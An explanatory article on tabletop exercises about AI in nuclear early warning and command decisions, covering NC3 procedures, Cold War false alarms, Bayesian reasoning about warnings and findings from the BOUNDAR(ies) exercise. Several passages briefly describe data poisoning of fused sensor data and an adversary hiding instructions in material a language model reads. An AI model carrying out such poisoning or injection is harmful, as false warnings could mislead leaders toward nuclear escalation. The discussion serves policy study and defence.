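# Tabletop exercises on AI in nuclear early warning and command decisions

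## What do these exercises put to the test?

A tabletop exercise on AI and nuclear command is a staged discussion in which people play national leaders and their advisers during a nuclear crisis, while an AI system supplies some of their information. The system may warn of a missile attack, estimate what an enemy intends, recommend a response or propose raising the readiness of nuclear forces. Think tanks and universities run most of the exercises whose results are public. Governments also rehearse nuclear decisions, but in secret. There is no public record of a leader facing a real launch decision with an AI adviser.

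These exercises mainly test people. Organisers usually write the AI's output beforehand, including any errors, and record the players' questions, doubts and orders. Interpreting these responses requires knowing the real chain of steps between a sensor and a launch, because every exercise places its players somewhere along it.

### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform leaders, and carry or block orders to use nuclear weapons. By some estimates, the American version comprises more than 200 separate systems (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). The figure appears in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published as background for its own scenario exercises. Most public detail concerns the United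 States, but other states organize NC3 differently. India and Pakistan place their weapons under collective authorities led by their prime ministers, so an exercise in which one president decides represents the United States better than Pakistan.

The chain starts with early warning, the detection and assessment of a possible missile attack using satellites, radars and intelligence. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars track the missile in flight. Software raises an alert when these signals exceed preset thresholds, such as a strong heat source or a ballistic path. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert in the American system requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems. Hays (2026) describes the same requirement in *On the Precipice*, a Federation of American Scientists study of the American system, but says satellite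 data alone might be enough to wake the president.

Officers then judge what the alert means. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes the Cold War procedure at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference call with the other command posts. The director then told everyone on the call whether the launch threatened North America. In Hays's account of the present system, participants in the first conferences assess the warning data. If the signs of an attack grow stronger, the president, the defense secretary and the head of Strategic Command (which runs US nuclear forces) join a missile attack conference on secure lines to confirm the details and coordinate a response. All of this must happen during the missile's flight, which can last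 half an hour or far less.

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. A military aide carries the war plans in a briefcase. The president chooses a prepared option or asks for one adapted to the crisis, then proves his identity with codes from a card. One option is launch under attack, which commonly means launching nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads arrive. (Hays calls this "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for waiting until the first detonations.) The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch before the warheads arrive, wait for the first explosions, or wait until the whole attack is over.

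If the president gives the order, the Pentagon's command centre turns it into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code sent over several channels at once. Aircraft with long trailing antennas can relay it to submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act independently before anything launches. Hays attributes these layers to two conflicting demands, that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that they never work without that order.

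The exercises also test decisions about alert posture, meaning how ready nuclear forces are to be used at a given moment. The United States grades its forces' readiness from DEFCON 5 (peacetime) to DEFCON 1 (nuclear war imminent or under way). Raising readiness allows a faster launch, and an opponent may notice the change.

AI could enter this chain at several points, and exercise designers mostly choose among four.

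In strategic warning, a model trained on past sensor data could replace or supplement the fixed thresholds. It could combine satellite and radar signals faster than people can, or separate real warheads from decoys. Experts disagree about how dangerous this is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants at a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists put early warning among the low-stakes uses. A year later, in the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a larger group gave AI fusion of early-warning data as an example of a use that might increase accidental error. The two groups probably differed partly because they had different software in mind. The 2025 group was discussing older programs with hand-written rules.

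A decision-support system gives assessments, predictions or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Such software already calculates when and where a missile will land. An AI version might also guess at the enemy's intentions or rank the president's options. Both groups of experts saw serious risk in these uses.

Adaptive targeting means updating and reordering targets as new intelligence arrives. An AI could keep generating strike options during a crisis, which would change what the president can choose from even if the AI never recommended anything.

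The last of the four is alert management, where software proposes or orders changes in readiness. The extreme case is automated launch. Leaders can also shorten the chain without AI through pre-delegation, which means authorizing subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The Soviet Perimeter system combined a few human operators with a good deal of automation.

Saltini and colleagues stress that warning, advice and targeting feed into one another. This matters for exercise design because if a faulty warning shapes the assessment and then the list of options, players may see three products that agree and treat the agreement as confirmation.

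### Discussion, game, experiment or drill

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator leads players in assigned roles through an unfolding scenario, and they discuss how to respond. The organisers advance the scenario by giving the players new pieces of information, called injects. An inject might be a card with the AI's estimate of an 80 per cent chance of attack and a note that the radars have detected nothing yet. The players argue, the person in the leader's role decides, and the organisers hand out the next card. The argument is often the most useful result because it shows why the group believed or dismissed the card.

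A wargame, in the strict sense, has opposing sides, and each team's moves change the other's situation. A move that seems cautious to the team making it can look like preparation for attack to the other. Many published exercises are what designers call 1.5-sided games, in which people play one side and the organisers script the opponent's moves without telling them. The script makes the groups comparable because they all face the same opponent, but it also removes the chance that an opponent will misread the players' moves.

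In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to versions of a task that differ in one respect, such as whether the same advice comes from a human analyst or an AI, and compare what they do. With enough people, a difference between the groups can be attributed to that one change. A single tabletop exercise with a dozen players cannot support that kind of claim, because one persuasive player may have determined the outcome. Some projects combine the two approaches by running the same discussion many times with one inject changed.

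In a drill, missile crews and warning officers practise the correct procedure until they can carry it out quickly and without mistakes, and an instructor can mark them on it. Nobody can mark players in a tabletop exercise this way, because there is no agreed right response to an ambiguous warning of nuclear attack.

The exercises here are about people. Simulations in which language models play the leaders measure how the models behave, so they belong to a separate line of research.

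### Believing a machine too much or too little

Psychologists distinguish two opposite errors in dealing with automated advice. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability and the other evidence justify, as when a driver follows the satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign. Algorithm aversion is discounting a machine's output more than equally good advice from a person, as when a manager abandons a sales-forecasting program after one bad month but keeps a human forecaster whose record is no better.

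Calibrated trust lies between the two and matches how often the source is right. If it rains on seven of every ten days for which a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, a person who treats that forecast as a seven-in-ten chance has calibrated trust in it.

To judge whether a decision showed automation bias, an observer needs to know how reliable the AI was, what the players knew about its reliability, and what other evidence they had. A team that followed the AI into a disaster may have acted reasonably if the organisers told the players that it was highly reliable and gave them nothing that contradicted it.

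It is also unclear whether national leaders would trust AI too much or too little. At a 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop, participants noted a considerable literature on people following machine instructions even when they could see reasons to refuse. Some thought older leaders would be slow to trust AI, while others said leaders often accept it more readily than people in the lower ranks. These were participants' opinions, which an exercise can begin to examine.

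### Two false alarms

Much of the material for the scenarios comes from two Cold War incidents. In both, a computer gave a false warning of an attack and people had to decide whether to believe it, though neither incident involved modern AI.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado falsely showed a mass missile attack on the United States. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive history based on declassified documents, explains that software simulating a Soviet attack was running as a test of the computers and somehow passed into the live warning display. This corrects press reports from the time, which blamed a staff member for loading the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

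In a memorandum collected in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how people caught the error. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The radars and warning satellites were working normally, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers at two other command posts spotted the mismatch in less than a minute because they received some of the sensor data directly rather than through the faulty display. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes, and nobody convened the higher conference that would have included the president.

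In the meantime, NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that the episode was, on the whole, reassuring, since human judgment had been able to override the computer. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, found this too comfortable, because the same officers might have been far readier to believe the alarm if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. Sagan's point is hard to dismiss. One success in a relatively calm week is little evidence of how officers would respond in a tense one, and scenario writers nearly always set their exercises in tense periods.

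The Air Force responded by building a separate site for software testing, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The report also lists five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, whose causes had little in common. A falling rocket body looked like a missile launch on radar. The Soviet Union fired submarine missiles in training, and one at first appeared to be heading for the United States. Twice in June 1980, a faulty computer part produced false attack reports. An exercise designer can therefore choose between a false alarm caused by a real event that the system misread and one with no real event behind it, and the checks that expose one may not expose the other.

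The direct path from sensors to command posts deserves particular attention where AI is involved, because a fusion program between every sensor and every officer might rule out the comparison that settled the matter in 1979. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical modern version of the 1979 failure, with more steps. One AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The label "exercise" is lost along the way, and an officer sees three consistent reports that all come from the same invented strike.

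The second alarm came on 26 September 1983, at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow. A new satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he doubted the system because it had only recently entered service. Ground radars later detected no missiles. Investigators traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite's sensors had registered as rocket flames. Much of the detail comes from Petrov's later interviews.

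Petrov had less evidence than the Americans in 1979, who could immediately compare the display with working sensors. He had to report before the radars could have detected an incoming missile, so he relied on what he thought a real attack would look like. He was right, but the same reasoning would have failed against an enemy who did open with a few missiles. Many AI scenarios put players in Petrov's position, where the machine gives a high confidence level, data from the second source has not arrived, and the leader wants an answer.

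### AI in nuclear command in 2026

The claim that AI is already part of nuclear command can be true or misleading, depending on the type of AI meant. The Federation of American Scientists reported after its 2025 workshop that the United States uses "classic" AI, programs that follow hand-written rules, in several parts of its nuclear forces, including to combine data for early warning. Such software has little in common with ChatGPT. According to the same report, the United States is likely exploring machine learning, but it is unclear whether it is considering generative AI, which produces text and images. Participants at the 2026 roundtable started from the premise that AI was already in parts of NC3 but did not say which type.

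Plans are easier to document than deployed systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in a March 2025 statement that the command would use AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions. He promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Congress wrote into the defense act for 2025 the principle that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's order. Hays quotes both texts and also describes a future satellite communications system meant to be ready for AI. But participants in the 2025 workshop said much of the present equipment is too old to run such software, and they knew of no agreed American standard for judging proposals to add it.

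In the most recent assessment, Scharre and Depp (2026) describe less emphasis on nuclear uses of AI than the plans might suggest. Revisiting their earlier work in *War on the Rocks*, they write that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, while the department concentrates on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They name cybersecurity for NC3 as one nuclear use still being worked on. They also note that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. By early 2025, four of the five major nuclear powers had made statements to that effect, but they had no shared account of what control requires in practice.

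Much of the rest is inference. Saltini and colleagues call it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated, and cite the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. But those partnerships concern research and risk evaluation, and don't show that AI is used in the president's conference call. They also expect AI in a new naval data link, although the manufacturer's description doesn't mention it. They acknowledge that they have to guess because much of the subject is secret. The public record is even thinner for other nuclear states.

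So the exercises mostly concern systems that governments may build, with abilities that the organisers had to imagine.

### The main exercises and experiments

The published exercises differ most in whose AI they examine and whether they involve any AI at all. The Institute for Security and Technology built its scenario around AI on the players' own side, in the three functions its primer describes. *Algorithmic Stability* (Jensen, Atalan and Macias, 2024) describes crisis games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which the researchers varied what players knew about a rival's AI.

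Other studies each isolate one part of the problem. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame about cyberattacks on nuclear command in which no AI advised the teams, but they were free to automate. Weiner and Kütt's *The Nuclear Biscuit* (2022) uses virtual reality to put one person at a time in the role of president during a missile warning. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how members of the public use an AI's advice when identifying aircraft, with no nuclear weapons involved.

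| Organiser or researchers | Year | Players | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology (Saltini and colleagues) | 2025 | Workshop participants | Supported warning, advice and targeting |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (Jensen and colleagues) | 2024 | Teams in a crisis between nuclear rivals | Belonged to the rival; players' knowledge of it varied |
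| Schneider and colleagues | 2023 | 580 people, in teams | Nothing; teams could choose to automate |
| Weiner and Kütt | 2022 | Individuals in the role of US president | Nothing; a conventional warning system reported an attack |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 2024 | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Advised on the identity of aircraft |

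## How much belief does a machine warning deserve?

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it has just reported one. A leader needs to know what share of the system's alarms are caused by real attacks. The 99 per cent figure is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm, so the probability that an attack is under way may not be 99 per cent. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, relates the two and gives a standard for judging whether players believed a machine too much or too little.

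### What one warning proves

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* gives the rule in this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the warning arrives, given everything else the leader knows. The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving this warning if there is an attack, divided by the probability of receiving it if there is none. For a simple alarm, this is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The posterior odds are the odds of an attack given the warning as well. The probability of an attack is then the posterior odds divided by one plus the posterior odds.

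The numbers in this example are invented. The chance of an attack before any warning is 1 in 1,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the occasions when there is no attack. The likelihood ratio of a warning is therefore 99, and the posterior odds of an attack are 99 to 999, or a probability of about 9 per cent.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 such occasions, 100 are attacks, and the system catches 99 of them. It also raises an alarm on 999 of the 99,900 harmless occasions, so 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real.

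A team that treated this warning as near-proof of an attack would be showing automation bias, but ignoring it would also be wrong, because an attack is now about 90 times as likely as it was before the warning.

Better detection would hardly change the result, since even a perfect detector with the same false-alarm rate would leave the chance of attack at about 9 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise the chance of attack to about 50 per cent.

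### When a second report counts

Now a second system of the same quality also reports an attack. If the two systems are independent, meaning that a false alarm in one does not make a false alarm in the other more likely, the leader multiplies the odds by 99 again, and the chance of an attack rises to about 91 per cent.

If the second system is watching and reports nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of 99, and the chance returns to 1 in 1,000. This is why the silence of the radars and satellites was such strong evidence against the NORAD display in 1979. Silence can also be evidence of an attack. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) argues that the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time.

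A second report drawn from the same data as the first adds no evidence. It would have appeared whether the first warning was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of attack stays at 9 per cent.

Many real cases fall between these two. If one in five of the first system's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, such as a fault in shared software, two warnings bring the chance of attack to only about 32 per cent. Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, judged in a 1987 study that several sensors were very unlikely to give false reports on the same day unless they shared a way of failing (summarised in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018).

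An infrared satellite and a radar work well together because few things cause false readings in both. Sunlight on clouds caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983, but it gives a radar no solid object to track. Specialists use the term "dual phenomenology" for the use of two physically different kinds of sensor. Peter Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, found this practice written into a declassified 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command.

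The same instruction calls for two satellites to view an area from different angles. Arms Control Wonk (2008) explains that a second view of the same heat signature helps rule out false alarms. But two infrared satellites are less independent than a satellite and a radar, and they may send data to the same ground station. According to Hayes, the American systems for strategic warning and for warning troops overseas share satellites and ground equipment, so a single fault could affect both.

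Engineers have long had to stop machines from counting the same thing twice. Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, showed mathematically that a system that fails to match up several detections of one event can produce far more false warnings than its designers expect. The 2011 instruction deals with a simpler case, in which sensors send each message over both a fast path and a slower, more durable one. Software then deletes the second copy.

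AI makes it harder to spot when the same evidence is counted twice. A fusion program may combine the infrared and radar data and correctly report a 91 per cent chance of attack. An officer then learns that the radar has detected missiles, multiplies the odds by 99 again and arrives at 99.9 per cent, although the program had already used the radar data. A language model that summarises the fused result adds another report but no new evidence. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, warns that such models can also introduce false details into surveillance summaries, and that people under pressure may find these hard to detect.

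Fusion may still help. Saltini and colleagues expect it to reduce false alarms and speed up confirmation. Richter and Tom (2026), who study Chinese military writing in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, accept that it can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep working if one fails. But they worry that a fused verdict can hide which sensor detected what. Under time pressure, operators might then rely on one high-confidence result instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree.

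Richter and Tom found Chinese experts optimistic that AI could sort real alarms from false ones. They judge that China probably has no firm requirement that two kinds of sensor confirm an alarm, but acknowledge that secrecy prevents high confidence. One sign that would change their minds is a separate program for each type of sensor, each giving its own assessment. A leader could then see whether the satellite and radar assessments agreed before reading the combined result.

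### What the formula cannot supply

The calculation needs accurate inputs, and the hardest to find is the prior, or how likely an attack seemed before the warning. With the same system as before, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

| Chance of attack before any warning | After one warning | After two independent warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
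| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 84% | 99.8% |

Nobody can get the prior probability of an attack by counting past cases. American officers held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences on possible missile threats each year from 1977 to 1983, according to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. None of those threats was a nuclear attack, so the record gives some information about false alarms but almost none about how often to expect a real attack. The prior therefore has to be a degree of belief. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of American command and control, cautions that probabilities based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy". Two reasonable players could start from different rows of the table and draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm.

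A crisis justifies a higher prior, but a leader should count it only once. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared sensors, radar and strategic intelligence. Any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so political tension and a single false alarm could together have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way. A leader who had already raised the prior from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 because of the crisis would be counting it twice by also citing it as confirmation of the alarm.

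Error rates are easier to measure than the prior, but only for conditions that testers can reproduce. Turner pointed out that forecasters of political crises can build a record in minor crises, while a system for detecting a mass missile attack can be tested only in limited trials, including other countries' missile tests. According to the 2011 instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never reduce it to zero. Strategic Command removed the system's performance measures from the public version. Hayes (2026) writes in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* that it remains unclear how the command would assess the reliability of AI.

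Conditions also change when war is near. According to Hayes, American operators might see six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift, while armies may fire hundreds in a day of a modern regional war. If such conditions raised the false-alarm rate in the example from 1 to 5 per cent, the chance that one warning meant a real attack would fall from 9 to about 2 per cent.

An adversary can make the error rates misleading. A false-alarm rate measured against clouds and falling rockets does not cover an enemy who creates false signals on purpose, perhaps in both sensor systems at once. If the system uses a language model, the enemy might hide instructions in the material the model reads. *War on the Rocks' Bolt Out of the Blue* describes how an enemy could instead try to prevent alarm, by arranging repeated false alarms so that officers hesitate over the real one, or by persuading them that a nuclear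 explosion was a meteorite. Turner noted, however, that an attempt to deceive the sensors may itself be a sign that an attack is coming.

### How sure is sure enough?

Even a correct probability does not settle what to do. That also depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let F be the harm from launching when there is no attack, and M the harm from holding back when the attack is real. If p is the probability of attack, launching reduces the expected harm only when

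p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as requiring the odds of attack to exceed F divided by M. If a false launch is 20 times as bad as a missed attack, the leader needs odds of more than 20 to 1, or a probability above about 95 per cent. The two independent warnings in the example, at 91 per cent, would not be enough. If a false launch is only five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 83 per cent and they would be.

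Launching does not stop the incoming warheads, so M includes only the harm that a launch would have prevented, chiefly the loss of missiles in their silos and of the ability to order a response. A country with submarines hidden at sea loses less by waiting than one that fears losing most of its force. This may partly explain why Chinese writers on AI worried mainly about missed attacks, unlike American analysts. Richter and Tom report this contrast from a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings.

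A response that does less harm if the warning is false requires less certainty. Suppose a needless bomber alert does one-hundredth of the harm of leaving the bombers unprepared for a real attack. The alert is then justified when the chance of attack is above about 1 per cent, so a single warning that implies a 9 per cent chance is enough. Turner proposed a scale of this kind, in which low-level warnings raise readiness and only the highest level leads to launch. The 2011 instruction is based on similar reasoning. It allows more false reports of short-range missiles aimed at troops overseas so that warnings arrive faster, but requires "unambiguous" warning of a strategic attack.

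A leader can also wait for another signal. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an analyst weighs the drawbacks of an alert now against the value of what later intelligence might reveal, and considers how much time the response needs to be effective. Waiting makes sense only if the new information could change the decision and would arrive in time.

A player who refuses to launch in an exercise may distrust the AI, or may believe it completely but think 91 per cent is too low to justify nuclear war. Organisers can't tell which from the order alone. To measure trust, they need to ask players how likely they think an attack is, before and after each report, as well as what they would do.

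### Learning from a war that has not happened

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the case that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, because it can process so much data quickly. At a public debate in January 2025, covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that faster recognition of patterns and flight paths would leave leaders more time to think.

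Her opponent, Paul Scharre, asked what data anyone would use to train a system for nuclear war. He expected AI to fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training, perhaps after years of good peacetime results had led people to stop checking it. His claim that AI cannot adapt to new situations is the weaker part of his argument, since it depends on how capable the software is. But even with a more capable model, there would still be no nuclear wars to test it against.

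Much of the disagreement comes from using "early warning" for different tasks. Developers have real examples for recognising a missile and calculating its path, because countries test missiles, launch satellites and fight conventional wars. They have no comparable examples for judging whether several launches are the start of a nuclear war. Mineiro's case is strongest for the first task and Scharre's for the second.

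The rarity of attacks can also lead a model to miss them. If a training set covers 10,000 days and includes one attack, a model that always predicts peace is right 99.99 per cent of the time but useless for warning. Developers can add artificial attacks to the data to correct this, but *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) objects that such data would reflect the developers' assumptions about how the enemy will fight.

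Artificial attacks in the training set also change what the model's confidence means. Suppose half the training cases are attacks, and the model reports an 80 per cent chance of attack that is accurate for that set. The likelihood ratio is 4, so with a real prior of 1 in 1,000 the chance of attack is only about 0.4 per cent. If the developers had already adjusted the figure for how rare attacks are, the chance would be 80 per cent. Players who receive a card with that number cannot know how much to believe it unless the organisers tell them whether it has been adjusted.

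## How did players respond as AI was added to warning, advice and targeting?

Players in BOUNDAR(ies), a tabletop exercise run by the Institute for Security and Technology, had more confidence in human advice than in AI advice, but were still willing to leave the AI running during a nuclear crisis (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, 2023). The US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the project, which also included roundtables and workshops. The institute's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) was a later, separate exercise with more than 60 participants.

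The players acted as national security advisers to an executive, such as a president, during a crisis among four fictional countries. Invented countries probably let serving officials speak more freely, since nobody has to defend or criticise real war plans. The players still treated the crisis as political, giving geography, alliances and domestic politics as much weight as the technology.

The project drew senior people from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House science office, along with AI researchers, particularly from AI safety. They took part under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Wehsener and colleagues don't say how many people played or how many times they ran the exercise. They refer readers to an appendix for the full design, but the published appendix contains only a list of possible diplomatic measures.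 The injects are not public, so outsiders can't check how reliable the AI was supposed to be or what other evidence the players had.

### From first integration to targeting

The organisers planned four main rounds, each of which gave AI another job, and two half-rounds in which an adversary caught up or the AI came under attack. Players sometimes decided whether to develop or deploy a system, and sometimes how to respond once it was in use. The published account omits the exact questions and groups the responses by subject instead of by round. Most subjects fit one round better than the others, but readers cannot tell whether players grew more wary as the AI moved closer to the launch decision.

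Round 1 dealt with the first integration of AI into nuclear command. In that round and later in the game, some players wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. Players also suggested treating the AI systems as demonstrations, and even telling the adversary that the systems were still in development. The adversary would have had trouble verifying this because it couldn't see whether a program's output was reaching the leader.

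In round 1.5, the adversary matched the players' AI and tried to outdo it. Players soon worried that the other side's software might be as biased as their own or worse, and that a government in a hurry would skip testing. They saw both benefits and risks in encouraging the adversary to test thoroughly. If the two sides shared testing methods, both might build more reliable systems, which would reduce the risk of war by mistake, and they could describe performance in the same terms. But sharing too much would give the adversary intelligence it could use to improve its own systems.

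Round 2 merged the first round's AI systems into one stream of data. Players feared data poisoning, or tampering with the data that a model learns from or reads so that it gives wrong results. They feared it most when leaders relied on a single system with a fused stream. This fear was sensible, because an attacker who corrupts the one program that handles every reading may also corrupt the evidence that would have exposed the tampering.

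In Round 3, a decision-support algorithm took the fused data as input, and the players' doubts about reliability were especially pronounced. They asked how accurate the algorithm was, where the data came from, how to tell normal from abnormal operation, and whether the algorithm would still work in unfamiliar conditions. They also objected to the lack of comprehensive accuracy figures and to how little militaries disclose about their testing. Testing was a top priority for every system the organisers presented.

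Those were good questions, but players could not have learned the false-alarm rate from a single accuracy figure, and what a warning means depends largely on that rate.

Round 3.5 concerned attacks on the decision-support system. Players asked how they could be certain that nobody had already poisoned the data. Some proposed going back to the last dataset they trusted, but asked whether this was technically possible. It would require knowing when the tampering began and discarding the most recent information, which in a crisis includes the adversary's latest moves.

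Leaders who don't suspect tampering may believe a false warning, but even a failed attack might make them suspicious enough to ignore a correct one. Wehsener and colleagues describe a "liar's dividend" for attackers who poison data, because the resulting confusion can paralyse decisions or cause unintended escalation.

Round 4 added targeting to the decision-support system, and players' reactions depended heavily on the tool. They found CasX, an algorithm for reducing casualties, fairly unproblematic. DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation, was far more controversial. Some thought it would be better suited to non-nuclear battlefield decisions, or useful if it offered ways to reduce the risk.

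Wehsener and colleagues don't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that escalation is harder to estimate than casualties. Casualty estimates depend largely on things people can measure, such as where civilians live and how far a blast reaches. There is almost no evidence about how an enemy leader would react to a nuclear strike, which is what an escalation estimate has to predict. Errors in escalation estimates are also more dangerous. If DialY wrongly reported a low risk of escalation, a president might order a strike he would otherwise have rejected.

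CasX may have deserved more criticism than it received, however. A president who hesitates to use nuclear weapons because of the civilian deaths might hesitate less if shown an option with a much lower death estimate. The algorithm could then affect whether he attacks, even though its stated purpose is only to limit the harm if he does.

### An idea to check or an answer to act on

Players kept asking exactly how the leader would use an algorithm's output. A technical expert among them distinguished between using AI to generate hypotheses and using it to verify them. In the first case, analysts still need to check the algorithm's suggestion that an attack is coming. In the second, they treat its prediction as the check.

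Suppose an algorithm reports that an adversary is preparing to launch because its mobile missiles have left their bases. Analysts who treat the report as a hypothesis look for separate evidence, such as satellite images of the launch sites or unusual military communications, and might discover that the missiles left for an annual exercise. But if the analysts already suspect an attack and use the algorithm to check their suspicion, they won't learn about the exercise if they stop looking once its output supports them.

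If the estimated chance of an attack is 1 in 100, an alert from a system that detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate raises it to only 50 per cent. That is a strong reason to look further, but not enough to call the attack verified.

The technical players generally found hypothesis generation easier to defend. They also thought interpretability, people's ability to understand what a model is doing, would be useful for it. If analysts can see which data led to a suggestion, they know where to start checking. In the example, they would see that the algorithm had relied on the missile movements and could ask what else might explain them.

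In *An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment* (2015), which tested modelling software for international interventions, planners rated the models as more useful for exploring a problem than for predicting what would happen. Their average rating for prediction was about neutral.

Hypothesis generation also has weaknesses. An algorithm can miss a real attack, so analysts still need to search without it. When it does suggest an attack, people may look harder for evidence that supports the suggestion than for evidence against it. Checking also takes time. If a missile will land in ten minutes and no other sensor can report before then, a leader may treat the hypothesis as verified even though the procedure forbids it.

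Wehsener and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how software is used as well as on the algorithm. The same program can therefore be reasonably safe for producing leads but dangerous for confirming an attack, and a test showing that its leads are useful would not justify using it for confirmation.

### What players meant by "explainable"

Many players said they would trust an AI system more if it were explainable, but engineers and policymakers meant different things by the word. To engineers, it means technical methods for making a model's results understandable, such as analysing the data used to build the model, designing a model whose workings people can follow, or generating an explanation after the model has answered. Policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion.

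Engineers and officials could easily agree that a system was explainable and still misunderstand each other. An engineer might call a system explainable because it highlights the sensor readings that most affected its result. An official might take "explainable" to mean that someone on the president's conference call will be able to say why the system reported an attack. Wehsener and colleagues fear that the misunderstanding would be discovered only in a nuclear crisis, when leaders were already relying on the system. They add that existing technical methods for explaining AI systems are limited.

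Some players saw explanation as a basic advantage of intelligence from human sources and analysts. They argued that people can give reasons for a judgment, while machines will not be able to explain how they arrived at an outcome. That argument is now partly outdated because current language models readily write explanations of their answers, although these may not match the calculations that produced the answers. People can also give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they believed something.

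An explanation may reveal an obvious mistake, such as a conclusion based on a broken sensor, but a leader can't learn from it how often the source is right. A false warning can come with a persuasive explanation. The officers who rejected NORAD's false display in 1979 relied on other sensors and didn't need to know what had gone wrong inside the computer.

The engineers and policymakers also distrusted the AI for different reasons. The engineers questioned whether systems like those in the scenario could exist. The policymakers could not judge this and mostly distrusted systems they found hard to understand. An engineer who dismissed an AI report may therefore have been objecting to the scenario rather than to AI.

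### Leaving the AI on without relying on it

Despite their doubts, players were willing to keep the systems on in a crisis and use the crisis to measure their accuracy and reliability. Some players were comfortable testing an AI system this way but not using it. For example, the AI system might have run alongside the existing warning system while analysts compared the two.

This has an advantage over peacetime testing, because it shows how the AI behaves amid the unusual military activity and possible deception of a crisis. But a single crisis provides very little data. If an AI with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate assessed the situation once a day for 30 days without an attack, and each day's result were independent, it would have about a one in five chance of raising no false alarms. With a 1 per cent rate, the chance would be about three in four. A month without false alarms would therefore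 be some evidence of the lower rate, but not enough to establish it.

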